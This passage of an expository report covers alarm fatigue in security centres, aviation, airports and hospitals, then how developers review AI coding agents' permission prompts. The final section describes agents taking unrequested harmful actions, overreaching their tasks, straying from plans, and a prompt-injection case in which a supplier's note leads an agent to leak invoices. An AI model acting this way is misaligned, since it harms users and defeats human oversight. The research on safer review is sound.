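The groups differed statistically significantly in precision and time, but not in true alarms caught. Layman and Roden concluded that a high share of false alarms makes analysts less precise and about 40 percent slower, but does not make them miss more attacks. One participant in the 86 percent group admitted escalating doubtful alarms "so that a threat would not go unnoticed".

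The fall in precision is weaker evidence of worse judgement than it seems, because precision drops automatically when true alarms are rarer. Suppose that people in both groups caught 78 percent of true alarms and wrongly escalated 20 percent of false ones. With 25 alarms of each kind, their precision would be 80 percent. With 7 true alarms and 43 false ones, it would be 39 percent. The actual averages were 80 and 42 percent, so the participants' judgement may hardly have changed. The senior analysts who receive the escalations would still notice the difference, since most of the second group's escalations would be false alarms.

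The result for time is also less certain. The paper describes the groups as randomly assigned, but Roden writes in his thesis that he put a whole class of 20 students into the 50 percent group by mistake. The thesis has the same group times and appears to use the same data. The 11 volunteers from outside the two classes he recruited from took longer, 23.6 minutes on average, and most of them ended up in the other group. If all 11 did, the rest of that group averaged about 16 minutes, against 14 in the 50 percent group, and the difference in recruitment between the groups would explain more than half of the gap in time.

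The thesis also helps explain which alarms people missed. Roden counted only 2 of the second group's 50 alarms as true, one of them deliberately obvious, and reported that the 26 participants missed just one true alarm between them. The later paper counted 7 as true, and by that count the same group caught 69 percent on average, against 78 percent for the first group. If the only change for this group was that five alarms were relabelled, its members caught nearly every obvious threat and a little over half of the doubtful ones. With seven true alarms per person, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a moderate rise in misses.

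Sawyer and Hancock found in 2018 that people missed a larger share of attacks when attacks were very rare. Participants in a simulated clerical job each handled 300 emails, of which 1, 5 or 20 percent were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1 percent, and accuracy fell faster and faster as attacks became rarer. At 1 percent, each participant faced only three attacks, so the result depends on many people each making a few decisions.

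Both results can be right. Real threats made up 14 percent of the alarms in Layman and Roden's harder condition and 1 percent of the emails in Sawyer and Hancock's, and Layman and Roden suggest that misses become a problem only when threats are that rare. The alarm reviewers also had no other task, whereas the clerical workers had to process messages while watching for attacks. Alarm reviewers could escalate without penalty when unsure, which keeps the threshold for escalating low, and they received no feedback to teach them how rare the threats were.

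Real analysts may have instructions like those of the alarm reviewers while looking for something about as rare as what the clerical workers sought. A flood makes real threats an even smaller share of the alerts. It also makes escalation harder, because the senior analysts who would receive the doubtful cases are short of time too.

### Where people kept responding

False alarms don't always lead people to ignore real alarms. In 2009, Christopher Wickens and colleagues looked for this cry-wolf effect among American air traffic controllers, using records of 495 alerts that two aircraft might come too close. Of these alerts, 45 percent were false, and the share ranged from 28 to 58 percent between control centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they responded more slowly or that the unanswered alerts included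 real conflicts.

The controllers were already watching the aircraft on radar and often changed a plane's course before the alert sounded, so they could judge an alert against what they already knew. They depended on the system more when a conflict was hard to visualise. An analyst who receives an alert about an unfamiliar server lacks this background and may need several minutes to gather it. The false alarm share was also much lower than in most SOCs, so the study cannot show that controllers would have coped if 99 percent of alerts had been false.

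Evidence on tornado warnings is more divided. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. A one standard deviation increase in that share was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths. Trainor and colleagues (2015) surveyed residents and found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action, although residents' own estimates of the false alarm share were only weakly related to the actual share. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found no link between a county's false alarm share and whether people took shelter.

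These studies measured different things. Deaths depend on housing and warning time as well as trust, and people may be less cautious than their survey answers about taking shelter suggest. One plausible reason for a weak effect is that many residents don't know how often warnings are wrong. They also get few warnings, can turn on the television or look at the sky before deciding, and lose only half an hour by sheltering, which is minor compared with being killed.

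Easy checks and independent evidence therefore seem to protect people better than a low false alarm share alone. Defenders can partly control both. An approval request that shows the server's owner, its normal behaviour and the reason for the proposed action gives the reviewer something like the controller's radar screen, provided that an attacker can't forge the information. The tornado evidence is a weaker guide for approval queues, because a reviewer who gets 300 requests in an hour will almost certainly notice that most of them are harmless.

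### Planted threats and practice

Planting harmless test threats among the real items can counter the low-prevalence effect by making threats less rare. Airports in many countries already do this with threat image projection, which is mainly used to train officers and measure their performance. Their X-ray machines insert a picture of a gun or explosive into the image of a passenger's bag and immediately confirm if the officer finds it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) report in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that detection improved at airports that adopted the system compared with airports that had not. The system's performance figures are secret, so the benefit is hard for outsiders to judge.

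Becker and colleagues tested the method in the laboratory. Volunteers searched for a T or an O among similar shapes, and each target appeared in 10 percent of the displays. In some blocks the researchers added 50 planted targets to 150 ordinary displays. The share of ordinary targets that people found rose from 68 to 76 percent in an experiment with 32 people, and from 69 to 74 percent in another with 81. False positives stayed rare.

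The gain depended on what the researchers planted. When every planted target was a T, people found more of the ordinary Ts but no more of the Os, because, as eye tracking showed, they had begun to look first at shapes that resembled the target they saw most often. Becker and colleagues think a broader category, such as weapons in general, might work better, but they have not tested it. A security team that plants only fake phishing alerts should not expect its analysts to get better at noticing stolen accounts.

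Planting threats also takes up reviewers' capacity. One in four displays in these blocks was a test, which raised the overall share of displays with a target from 20 to 40 percent. A team whose queue contains 1 percent real threats would have to add 320 tests to every 1,000 requests to raise the share to 25 percent. That might be manageable on a quiet day, but during a flood every test delays a real decision. A team can still use a few planted threats to check whether reviewers are reading, as Reid and colleagues recommend, even if they are too few to change reviewers' expectations.

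Short bursts of practice are an alternative. Wolfe and colleagues interrupted a long search for rare targets with a brief block in which half the images contained a target, and told people after each image whether they had been right. People found more of the rare targets in the next block. Becker and colleagues got a similar benefit from a burst of 50 practice displays, and found no reliable difference between a burst and the same number of planted targets spread through the task. Practice with frequent threats may also help people learn what a threat looks like. Layman and Roden describe an experiment by Dutt and colleagues in which people trained on alarms that were 52 percent real later caught more threats and raised fewer false alarms than people trained on alarms that were 12 percent real.

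These experiments measured benefits within a session, so they don't show whether a burst at the start of a SOC shift would still help at the end. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. Two reviewers per item would halve a team's capacity, and experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a second reviewer reduces the low-prevalence effect.

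Other ideas have worked less well. Becker and colleagues list experiments in which the effect persisted despite a forced delay before answering, a video camera aimed at the searcher, or an eye tracker that pointed out unsearched areas. A forced delay is easy to build into an approval queue as a timer on the approve button. It may stop some hasty clicks, but it doesn't change what the reviewer expects to find.

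Changing the question has worked better, at least in the laboratory. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* describes three experiments, with about 40 adults each, in which people picked the item most similar to a target in every display instead of saying whether a target was present. It reports that this dramatically reduced the low-prevalence effect. But people picked an item every time, so somebody still had to decide whether it was a real target. When other researchers added that decision as a second step, the effect came back. The method might still help a reviewer choose which of twenty requests to examine first.

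### Breaks and rotation

Breaks address fatigue, which is a different problem from expecting too few threats. In Mackworth's experiments, people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not show the usual decline. Sawyer and colleagues recommend 30-minute shifts because their volunteers' performance dropped after 30 minutes, but they did not test such shifts.

The most realistic evidence comes from an airport. European rules require X-ray screeners to take a break or change tasks after 20 minutes. In a four-month field study by Buser and colleagues (2023), 22 screeners worked for up to 60 minutes at a time while 19 others kept to the usual 20. The longer sessions did no measurable harm when the workload was low or average. When it was high, the screeners sped up as the session went on and found fewer threats.

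Fixed breaks may matter little on an ordinary night in a SOC but a great deal during a flood, when a small team has the least time to spare. A reviewer who can decide 30 requests an hour can decide only 20 if she rests for ten minutes in every thirty. If 27 requests arrive an hour, the backlog grows by seven an hour unless someone else covers her breaks.

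## What have hospitals learned from too many alarms?

Most of the experiments on false alarms and rare threats used volunteers for an hour or two. Hospital staff work among alarms for years, and many devices log every alarm, so researchers can count the alarms and sometimes see how people responded.

Two kinds of hospital alert are relevant to approval queues. A bedside monitor sounds an alarm when a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing or oxygen level crosses a limit. The alarm competes for a nurse's attention but doesn't stop her from doing other work, much like an alert in a security operations centre. A prescribing system interrupts a doctor with a warning when she orders a drug that may react badly with another one the patient takes. She must change the order or dismiss the warning before continuing. This is close to an approval prompt, and the quickest way past either one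 is to click through.

### Alarms at the bedside

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms in 31 days. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which works out to 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

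Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six heart-rhythm problems against the recorded signals, and found that 88.8 percent were false.

| Alarm | Number | False alarm share |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (chaotic rhythm, no pulse) | 158 | 32% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (dangerously fast rhythm) | 3,861 | 87% |
| Pause (no beat for three seconds) | 2,239 | 88% |
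| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (usually harmless) | 4,361 | 95% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (very slow rhythm) | 1,260 | 97% |

A single patient caused 5,725 of these alarms, or 45 percent. This patient's heartbeats produced only a weak signal in most of the monitor's leads (its electrical views of the heart), so the software missed beats that were visible in another lead. Even if all 5,725 alarms were false, about 80 percent of the rest were also false, so this patient doesn't explain the overall result.

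Another patient had a long-standing irregular heartbeat and a heart rate of 130 to 135, just above the hospital's standard limit of 130. These two conditions set off more than 30,000 alarms in six days, which security analysts would call benign triggers. A nurse could have stopped most of the alarms by raising the limit to 150 and turning the rhythm alarm into a silent message, but nobody changed the settings.

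True alarms rarely required action either. Drew and colleagues found 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of the 168 episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. Those 12 were life-threatening and came from six patients, five of whom died.

Staff also lacked some of the evidence they needed to judge an alarm quickly. The monitors recorded seven leads but displayed only two. When a patient brushed his teeth, for example, the movement could make six leads look like a lethal rhythm while the seventh showed a normal heartbeat. The screen often didn't display the normal lead, so a nurse had to print all seven to see it.

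Hospitals outside San Francisco had a similar problem. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (2016) covered 24 observational studies, in which the share of alarms that needed any attention or treatment ranged from less than 1 percent to 36 percent. The rest were non-actionable, meaning they were false, or true but unimportant.

### Do more alarms slow nurses down?

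A 2015 study of video recordings from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, by Christopher Bonafide and colleagues, comes closest to a dose-response curve for alarm fatigue. They matched 210 hours of video with about 5,000 alarms to measure how long nurses took to reach the bedside. Only 13 percent of alarms in intensive care and 1 percent on the ordinary ward were actionable. According to The Hospitalist's *More alarms mean slower response in PICU, pediatric wards*, nurses exposed to more than 80 non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours took more than twice as long to respond as those exposed to 29 or fewer. Response time rose in steps with exposure, a statistically significant trend in both units.

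A second study, on an adult ward, found a smaller and less regular difference. Nurses took about 58 seconds to respond to the patients with the most alarms, 45 seconds for those with the fewest, and 42 seconds for those in between. The study found no link between response time and false alarms in particular.

Neither study experimentally changed the number of alarms. A nurse who has just had 80 useless alarms in two hours probably has sicker or more restless patients, and may be slow because she is busy with them. Bonafide considered alarm fatigue the most likely explanation, but his team then ran a larger study that could account for patients' condition and nurses' workload.

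That study followed 38 nurses and 100 patients over 551 hours of video. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports an average response time of seven minutes for all alarms but under one minute for those that called for action. Nurses responded fastest when the alarm signalled a lethal rhythm. So a slow average response doesn't necessarily mean that patients in danger are waiting. The nurses seem to have been good at predicting which alarms mattered, and to have left the others until they had time.

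Other results from the same study fit the fatigue explanation better. Response times got a little longer with each hour of a shift, and nurses with less than a year of experience responded faster than their colleagues. Newer nurses may not yet be used to the alarms, or they may be less able to tell which ones can wait.

### Warnings that doctors click through

Doctors dismiss most drug warnings. A 2006 review, the usual source for this claim, found that they overrode between 49 and 96 percent. Newer figures from single hospitals are mostly near the top of that range. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92 percent of 7,098 drug interaction warnings in 2020.

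A doctor who overrides an alert may still follow its advice. In 33 percent of the Saudi overrides, the doctor's stated reason was that they would monitor the patient as recommended, and in another 27 percent that they would adjust the dose as recommended. Some no doubt meant it, but others may have picked whichever reason let them continue. In the *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* survey, 55 percent of doctors admitted dismissing alerts without reading them, although 76 percent found alerts helpful.

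A few alerts can cause a large share of overrides. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* examined a health system with about 1,500 different interruptive alerts in the first half of 2023. Eleven of them produced nearly half of all overrides. Users overrode those 11 about 95 percent of the time and the others about 75 percent of the time.

Doctors take more notice of warnings that tell them something new. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings that appeared only if a genetic test had shown that the patient breaks down certain painkillers slowly. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of the 2,361 warnings (63 percent). They accepted 96 percent when the patient had no record of taking such a painkiller, but only 40 percent when there was a record. This may be good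 judgement, since a patient's earlier safe use of a drug is a reason to doubt a warning about it.

### Workload and repetition

Two common explanations for these overrides are that doctors are too busy and that they have seen the warnings too often. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested these explanations separately in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, for example to offer a vaccine or order a test, and 326,000 drug warnings.

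Ancker and colleagues measured the amount of work by how many patients and visits each clinician had in a year. They measured the work's complexity partly by how many alerts appeared per visit and how many conditions the patients had. They counted an alert as a repeat if the same clinician had already seen it for the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug warnings were repeats.

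The share of reminders that clinicians accepted did not vary detectably with their workload, measured in visits. But each additional reminder per visit went with a 30 percent lower acceptance rate, for example 14 percent instead of 20 percent. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeated reminders went with a 10 percent lower rate. The drug warnings are weaker evidence about causes, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1 percent of them, which left little room for a decline.

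A clinician's first response to a drug warning also predicted their later ones. Clinicians who overrode a warning the first time overrode 99.9 percent of its repeats for the same patient, compared with 58 percent for those who first accepted it.

Ancker and colleagues also looked for signs of habituation in six newly introduced reminders, and only one showed an early peak and then a decline. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and patients who came late in the season had often had the vaccine elsewhere. Clinicians also kept accepting the warnings based on genetic tests, at rates between 60 and 66 percent in every year from 2020 to 2024. However, Ancker and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which doctors' response rate to alerts asking them to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks.

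The New York findings have two weaknesses that matter for approval queues. First, cause and effect may be reversed. A reminder to order a test probably keeps coming back until somebody orders it, so clinicians who decline reminders will see more of them, and more repeats. Second, yearly totals don't measure time pressure. A doctor can see 2,000 patients a year at a comfortable pace, whereas a flood compresses the work into an hour or two. The study therefore gives little reason to think reviewers would cope with a sudden rush, and the experiments on fast-moving displays suggest they would not.

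Even so, whether the problem is workload or repetition affects how to defend against flooding. More reviewers will help if there is too much work, but if the problem is repetition, each extra reviewer may also get used to the same requests, and a steady trickle of similar requests could wear down even a team that has plenty of time to read them. Combining identical requests into one would help with both problems and takes little effort. Ancker and colleagues similarly suggest that hospitals stop repeating an alert to the same clinician about the same patient.

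Combining requests has its own risk, because one answer covers the whole group. The reviewer may approve a harmful request without opening it if it looks enough like the harmless ones to be grouped with them. Reviewers' tendency to repeat their first answer creates a similar risk when requests arrive one at a time. A queue can reduce both risks by showing the reviewer how requests differ and what has changed since she last approved one.

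### When an alarm goes unanswered

In 2010 a patient died at a well-known American hospital while connected to a monitor. According to Drew and colleagues, the monitor sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day could recall hearing them. Federal investigators took this as a sign of alarm fatigue, "which contributed to the patient's death".

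The investigators inferred what the nurses had experienced from what the nurses could not remember. This is better evidence than Senate staff had about Target's analysts, but it is indirect. The nurses may have heard the alarms and dismissed them, or they may have stopped noticing them.

*Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* describes a second case, though the account is second-hand and its details are uncertain. An intensive care nurse in a Chinese hospital told interviewers about a colleague who had her back to a patient when his blood pressure suddenly dropped. Someone had silenced the blood-pressure alarm, so it did not sound and staff noticed late. They revived the patient, but he did not recover well.

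Nobody has a reliable count of deaths from alarm fatigue. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* cites 566 alarm-related deaths reported by the US Food and Drug Administration, but some of these presumably involved broken equipment or wrong settings rather than fatigue, and hospitals probably fail to report others.

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, also attributed deaths to alarm fatigue, according to *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*. In 2013 the commission announced a national safety goal that required hospitals to make alarm safety a priority and identify the most important alarms to manage. By 2016, hospitals also had to have policies and procedures for managing those alarms.

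### Fewer alarms, but safer patients?

The simplest way to reduce alarms is to change the limits that trigger them. A randomised trial from 1997 tested this in a recovery room, where patients wake up after surgery. Lowering the oxygen alarm limit from the usual 90 percent to 85 percent cut alarms by 61 percent. But 6 percent of patients then had low oxygen for more than a minute, compared with 2 percent under the usual limit, because some of the alarms that the new setting removed had been prompting nurses to help.

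Hospitals can instead wait a few seconds before sounding the alarm. The same researchers calculated that a 15-second delay would have prevented about as many alarms as the lower limit, but staff would have learned later about sudden, severe drops in oxygen. Delays are attractive because so many alarms end by themselves. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* counted 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, and 87 percent lasted 30 seconds or less.

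Some hospitals have also reduced alarms by combining several measures. One heart unit cut audible alarms by 89 percent, mainly by changing limits and alarm priorities, with no increase in adverse events. A children's ward went from 180 alarms per patient per day to 40 by adjusting the limits, adding delays, replacing electrodes daily and ending monitoring for children who no longer needed it. Its staff reported no missed emergencies. However, emergencies are rare on such wards, so a short project can easily pass without a missed one even if the risk has risen.

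Setting alarm limits for each patient has had uneven results. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reviewed nine studies from 2021 to 2025. In one, adjusting heart-rate and breathing limits by about 15 percent reduced non-actionable alarms by up to 43 percent, and the researchers reported no loss of safety. In another, the total number of alarms rose after nurses began tailoring the limits. The review also cites a meta-analysis of alarm-reduction measures that found only a small overall effect on the number of alarms.

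These studies rarely measured what happened to patients. Ferreira and colleagues warn against treating a fall in alarms as proof of better care. In *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026) found little direct evidence that such programmes made patients safer. They describe one noise-reduction programme at a German hospital whose modest benefits had partly faded by a later check.

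An older project did report better outcomes. After a hospital ward began monitoring every patient's oxygen, with wide limits and delayed alarms, emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges and transfers to intensive care fell by about half. Each patient set off only about four alarms a day. The improvement may have come from the added monitoring rather than from keeping alarms rare, but the results suggest that a monitor can be useful without sounding often.

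The best recent evidence on removing alarms comes from a randomised trial in Melbourne, *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025). It studied alarms that sound when a patient at risk of falling gets out of a bed or chair. Eighteen wards started with their usual use of these alarms and switched, at different times over ten months, to using few or none. Staff could still use an alarm if they judged it essential.

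Before the trial, hospital representatives agreed that they would accept an increase of up to 2 falls per 1,000 patient days in exchange for eliminating the alarms. The estimated increase on wards that reduced their use was 0.22, with an upper confidence limit just under 2. For wards that were meant to stop using alarms, the estimate was 0.90 and the limit was 3.68, so the trial couldn't rule out an unacceptable rise. Many wards did not keep to their assigned level, which makes it harder to distinguish the effects of the two policies. Patients on the wards that gave up alarms reported that alarms disturbed their sleep less.

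This result supports cutting back on an alarm of doubtful value while letting staff keep it for the patients who need it most. It supports abolishing the alarm much less strongly. The trial also measured the harm the alarm was supposed to prevent, which most other studies did not.

Removing drug warnings has been tested less rigorously. The hospital in *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* dropped two kinds of non-critical warning, about 13,000 a month, and saw no significant change in what doctors prescribed. The warnings were probably doing little good, but a rare prescribing error that they used to catch would hardly show up in monthly totals.

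People can also keep responding poorly to alarms after conditions improve. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive care nurses received a manual on handling alarms, and the share of alarms they responded to effectively rose from 39 to 47 percent. They still silenced, ignored or delayed responding to more than half.

### Hospital alarms have no adversary

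False alarms in hospitals come from loose electrodes, badly chosen alarm limits and patients brushing their teeth. These causes don't adapt when staff find a way to filter them out, but an attacker might, which limits how far the hospital results apply to flooding.

Delays, for example, work in hospitals because most unimportant alarms end within seconds, but an attacker staging a harmless event can keep it going. Removing alerts that people nearly always override is also less safe if an attacker can trigger one of them at will, because a few weeks of staged events could get a useful alert overridden so often that the organisation removes it. Although a hospital can eliminate a large share of its alarms by fixing one patient's settings or 11 bad rules, an attacker can spread a flood across many sources so that no single fix stops much of it.

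The Philadelphia nurses' speed may be the hardest result to carry over to approval queues. When an alarm called for action, they reached the bedside within a minute on average, partly because they knew their patients and could often tell an important alarm from a trivial one. A flood of convincing fake emergency alarms would take away that advantage. Nurses would have to respond to each one as quickly as to a real emergency, and if they learned to distrust such alarms, they would respond more slowly to the real ones.

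Checking a signal against independent evidence is more likely to keep working during an attack. Drew and colleagues' reviewers could dismiss an apparent cardiac arrest if a separate sensor in the patient's artery showed a normal pulse. Similarly, a request for a security team to isolate a server could include evidence from a system that the server doesn't control. An attacker who has taken over only that server could forge the server's logs, but not the records of the network equipment around it.

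## How carefully do people check what AI agents ask to do?

Many software developers now use coding agents, AI systems that write and run software on the developer's own computer. These agents often stop to ask for permission, so each developer has a small approval queue of prompts much like the drug warnings that doctors click through. Unlike a network analyst, the developer is usually checking for the agent's mistakes rather than for an attacker.

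### Why one session produces so many prompts

A coding agent works in a loop. Its language model chooses an action, such as editing a file or running a test. A surrounding program carries out the action, and the model uses the result to choose the next one. A session can include hundreds of these steps, and the program can pause at any of them to ask the user for approval.

Coding agents differ in when they ask a person for approval. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked before every file change and every shell command (a text instruction to the operating system), according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. OpenAI's Codex runs commands in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and asks when a command needs to reach outside it.

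*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reports tests on 112 tasks, each requiring a single file operation, such as copying or deleting a file. Claude Code averaged 0.9 prompts per task and Google's Gemini CLI averaged 2.2, even though the test program chose "don't ask again" whenever it could. At those rates, a session with a few hundred operations could easily produce more than a hundred prompts. "Don't ask again" has limited effect because agents write long commands that rarely recur exactly, including one from Codex that was 330 characters long. A rule allowing only that exact command saves no future prompts, but a rule allowing any command that starts with the same few characters may permit edits to any file.

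Many users therefore turn off some or all of the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of those rules covered programs such as Python, which can run any code, so they allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off entirely.

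### One dangerous command among many

The best evidence on how well people check the remaining prompts comes from an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and they worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text of the prompt had changed.

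Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. An automatic classifier, a second AI model that judges each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, hardly more than the classifier alone.

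Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The decline looks like fatigue or habituation, but neither can explain most of the misses, because about five in six testers approved the command even when it came early. They probably didn't expect to see a dangerous command. The experiments on rare targets suggest that such expectations matter a great deal, and the dangerous command was one prompt among possibly dozens.

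The decline may also be smaller than it looks. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't mention randomizing when the command appeared, and the people who had answered 50 prompts before seeing it may have clicked faster from the start.

It is hard to know how well the result applies to developers at work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer with a real project. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4 percent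 of those the classifier checked. So people do let serious mistakes through in their own work. The comparison with the classifier is weaker evidence, since an AI model graded the harm and people who choose manual approval may do different work.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in manual review looking poor. It had been more cautious earlier in the year, when it conceded in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that the classifier was arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. The experiment suggests that few people check that carefully.

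### What developers say about their own habits

Developers seem to overestimate how carefully they check requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Respondents could choose more than one answer. About 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them, and 21 percent said they approved by default. Some 77 percent said they took more care over requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, which is hard to reconcile with 86 percent of Anthropic's testers approving a clearly dangerous command.

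A third of the respondents admitted they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar ones and "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent to save time.

Reviewing agents' code carefully doesn't seem to make people careful about approving agents' actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about how closely they checked both. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the code afterwards can't replace checking the action, because a command can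 delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action in the survey. These results are self-reported and don't show that learning about risks makes people careless, but they are a reason to doubt that an organisation can fix the problem by warning its staff.

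### Single prompts and whole plans

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent of prompts if 97 percent were harmless. Users are much more critical of the plans an agent presents before it starts work, rejecting 39 percent of them.

The contrast suggests that people might review better if agents asked them about fewer, larger decisions. But a plan also contains more to object to. Suppose a user objects to 3 percent of individual decisions, independently of one another. The chance that she objects to at least one of n decisions in a plan is

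1 − 0.97ⁿ

With 16 decisions in the plan, this comes to 39 percent. A user who is no more critical of each decision than of single prompts would then reject plans at the rate Anthropic observed. She also loses little by rejecting a plan, since the work hasn't started, and she may just be asking for a different approach.

Interviews suggest that people skim plans too. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten practitioners, most of them at large software companies. Six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or moving straight past them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to check the result later. *Waypoint* also cites another planning system whose users approved 82 percent of plans, so the high rejection rate in Claude Code may not be typical.

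In a second experiment, people who received fewer requests weren't stricter about them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

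| Who decided which actions needed approval | Average number of requests | Approval rate for requests beyond the task |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the assistant asked about everything | 18 | 40% |
| An AI model | 10 | 46% |
| The user, with rules set in advance | 10.9 | 67% |

The higher rate for people who set their own rules is hard to interpret, because they saw a request only if they had chosen to be asked about that kind of action. Approving an extra action wasn't always a mistake either. Most people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and some may well have been glad of it. Eighteen requests are also probably too few to tire anyone, so a shorter list could do little to reduce fatigue. Yan's results suggest that fewer prompts alone won't make people careful, but they don't rule out a benefit from cutting hundreds of prompts to ten.

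The layout of a plan can affect what reviewers pay attention to. Felder and colleagues built a tool that splits a plan into parts and lists its assumptions, and tried it with 16 developers. Developers made more changes concerning what the software should do and how to test it with this tool than with the ordinary planning features of Claude Code and Codex, but they also took longer. A well-reviewed plan protects the user only if the agent follows it, and Felder and colleagues cite a study of almost 17,000 agent runs in which agents frequently departed from their plans.

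### Prompts that hide what will happen

Careful reading isn't always enough to catch a harmful request. Among the 290 reports of file damage and leaks in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, problems with user review played a part in 105, and in 31 of those the prompt didn't give users the information they needed. Users need to know what a command will do to their files, but the prompt shows only the command. For instance, an agent may make a routine request to build a project. If the project depends on a component that an attacker has tampered with, the build may also read the user's secret login key, and the prompt wouldn't show this.

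A request can also look harmless because the problem lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the user can't tell from the approval prompt that the file contains what she wanted to keep private.

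Hossain and colleagues tested how much extra information helps. They divided 80 volunteers into four groups, and each person judged six unsafe and six legitimate requests.

| Information on the screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
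| Exact details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Better information helped a lot overall, although the last improvement, from 33 to 24 percent, could be due to chance. Even people with the ordinary short prompt refused 45 percent of unsafe requests, over three times the share that Anthropic's testers refused. The two experiments differed in many ways, but one likely reason for the higher refusal rate is that half of the requests here were unsafe, so people soon learned to expect them.

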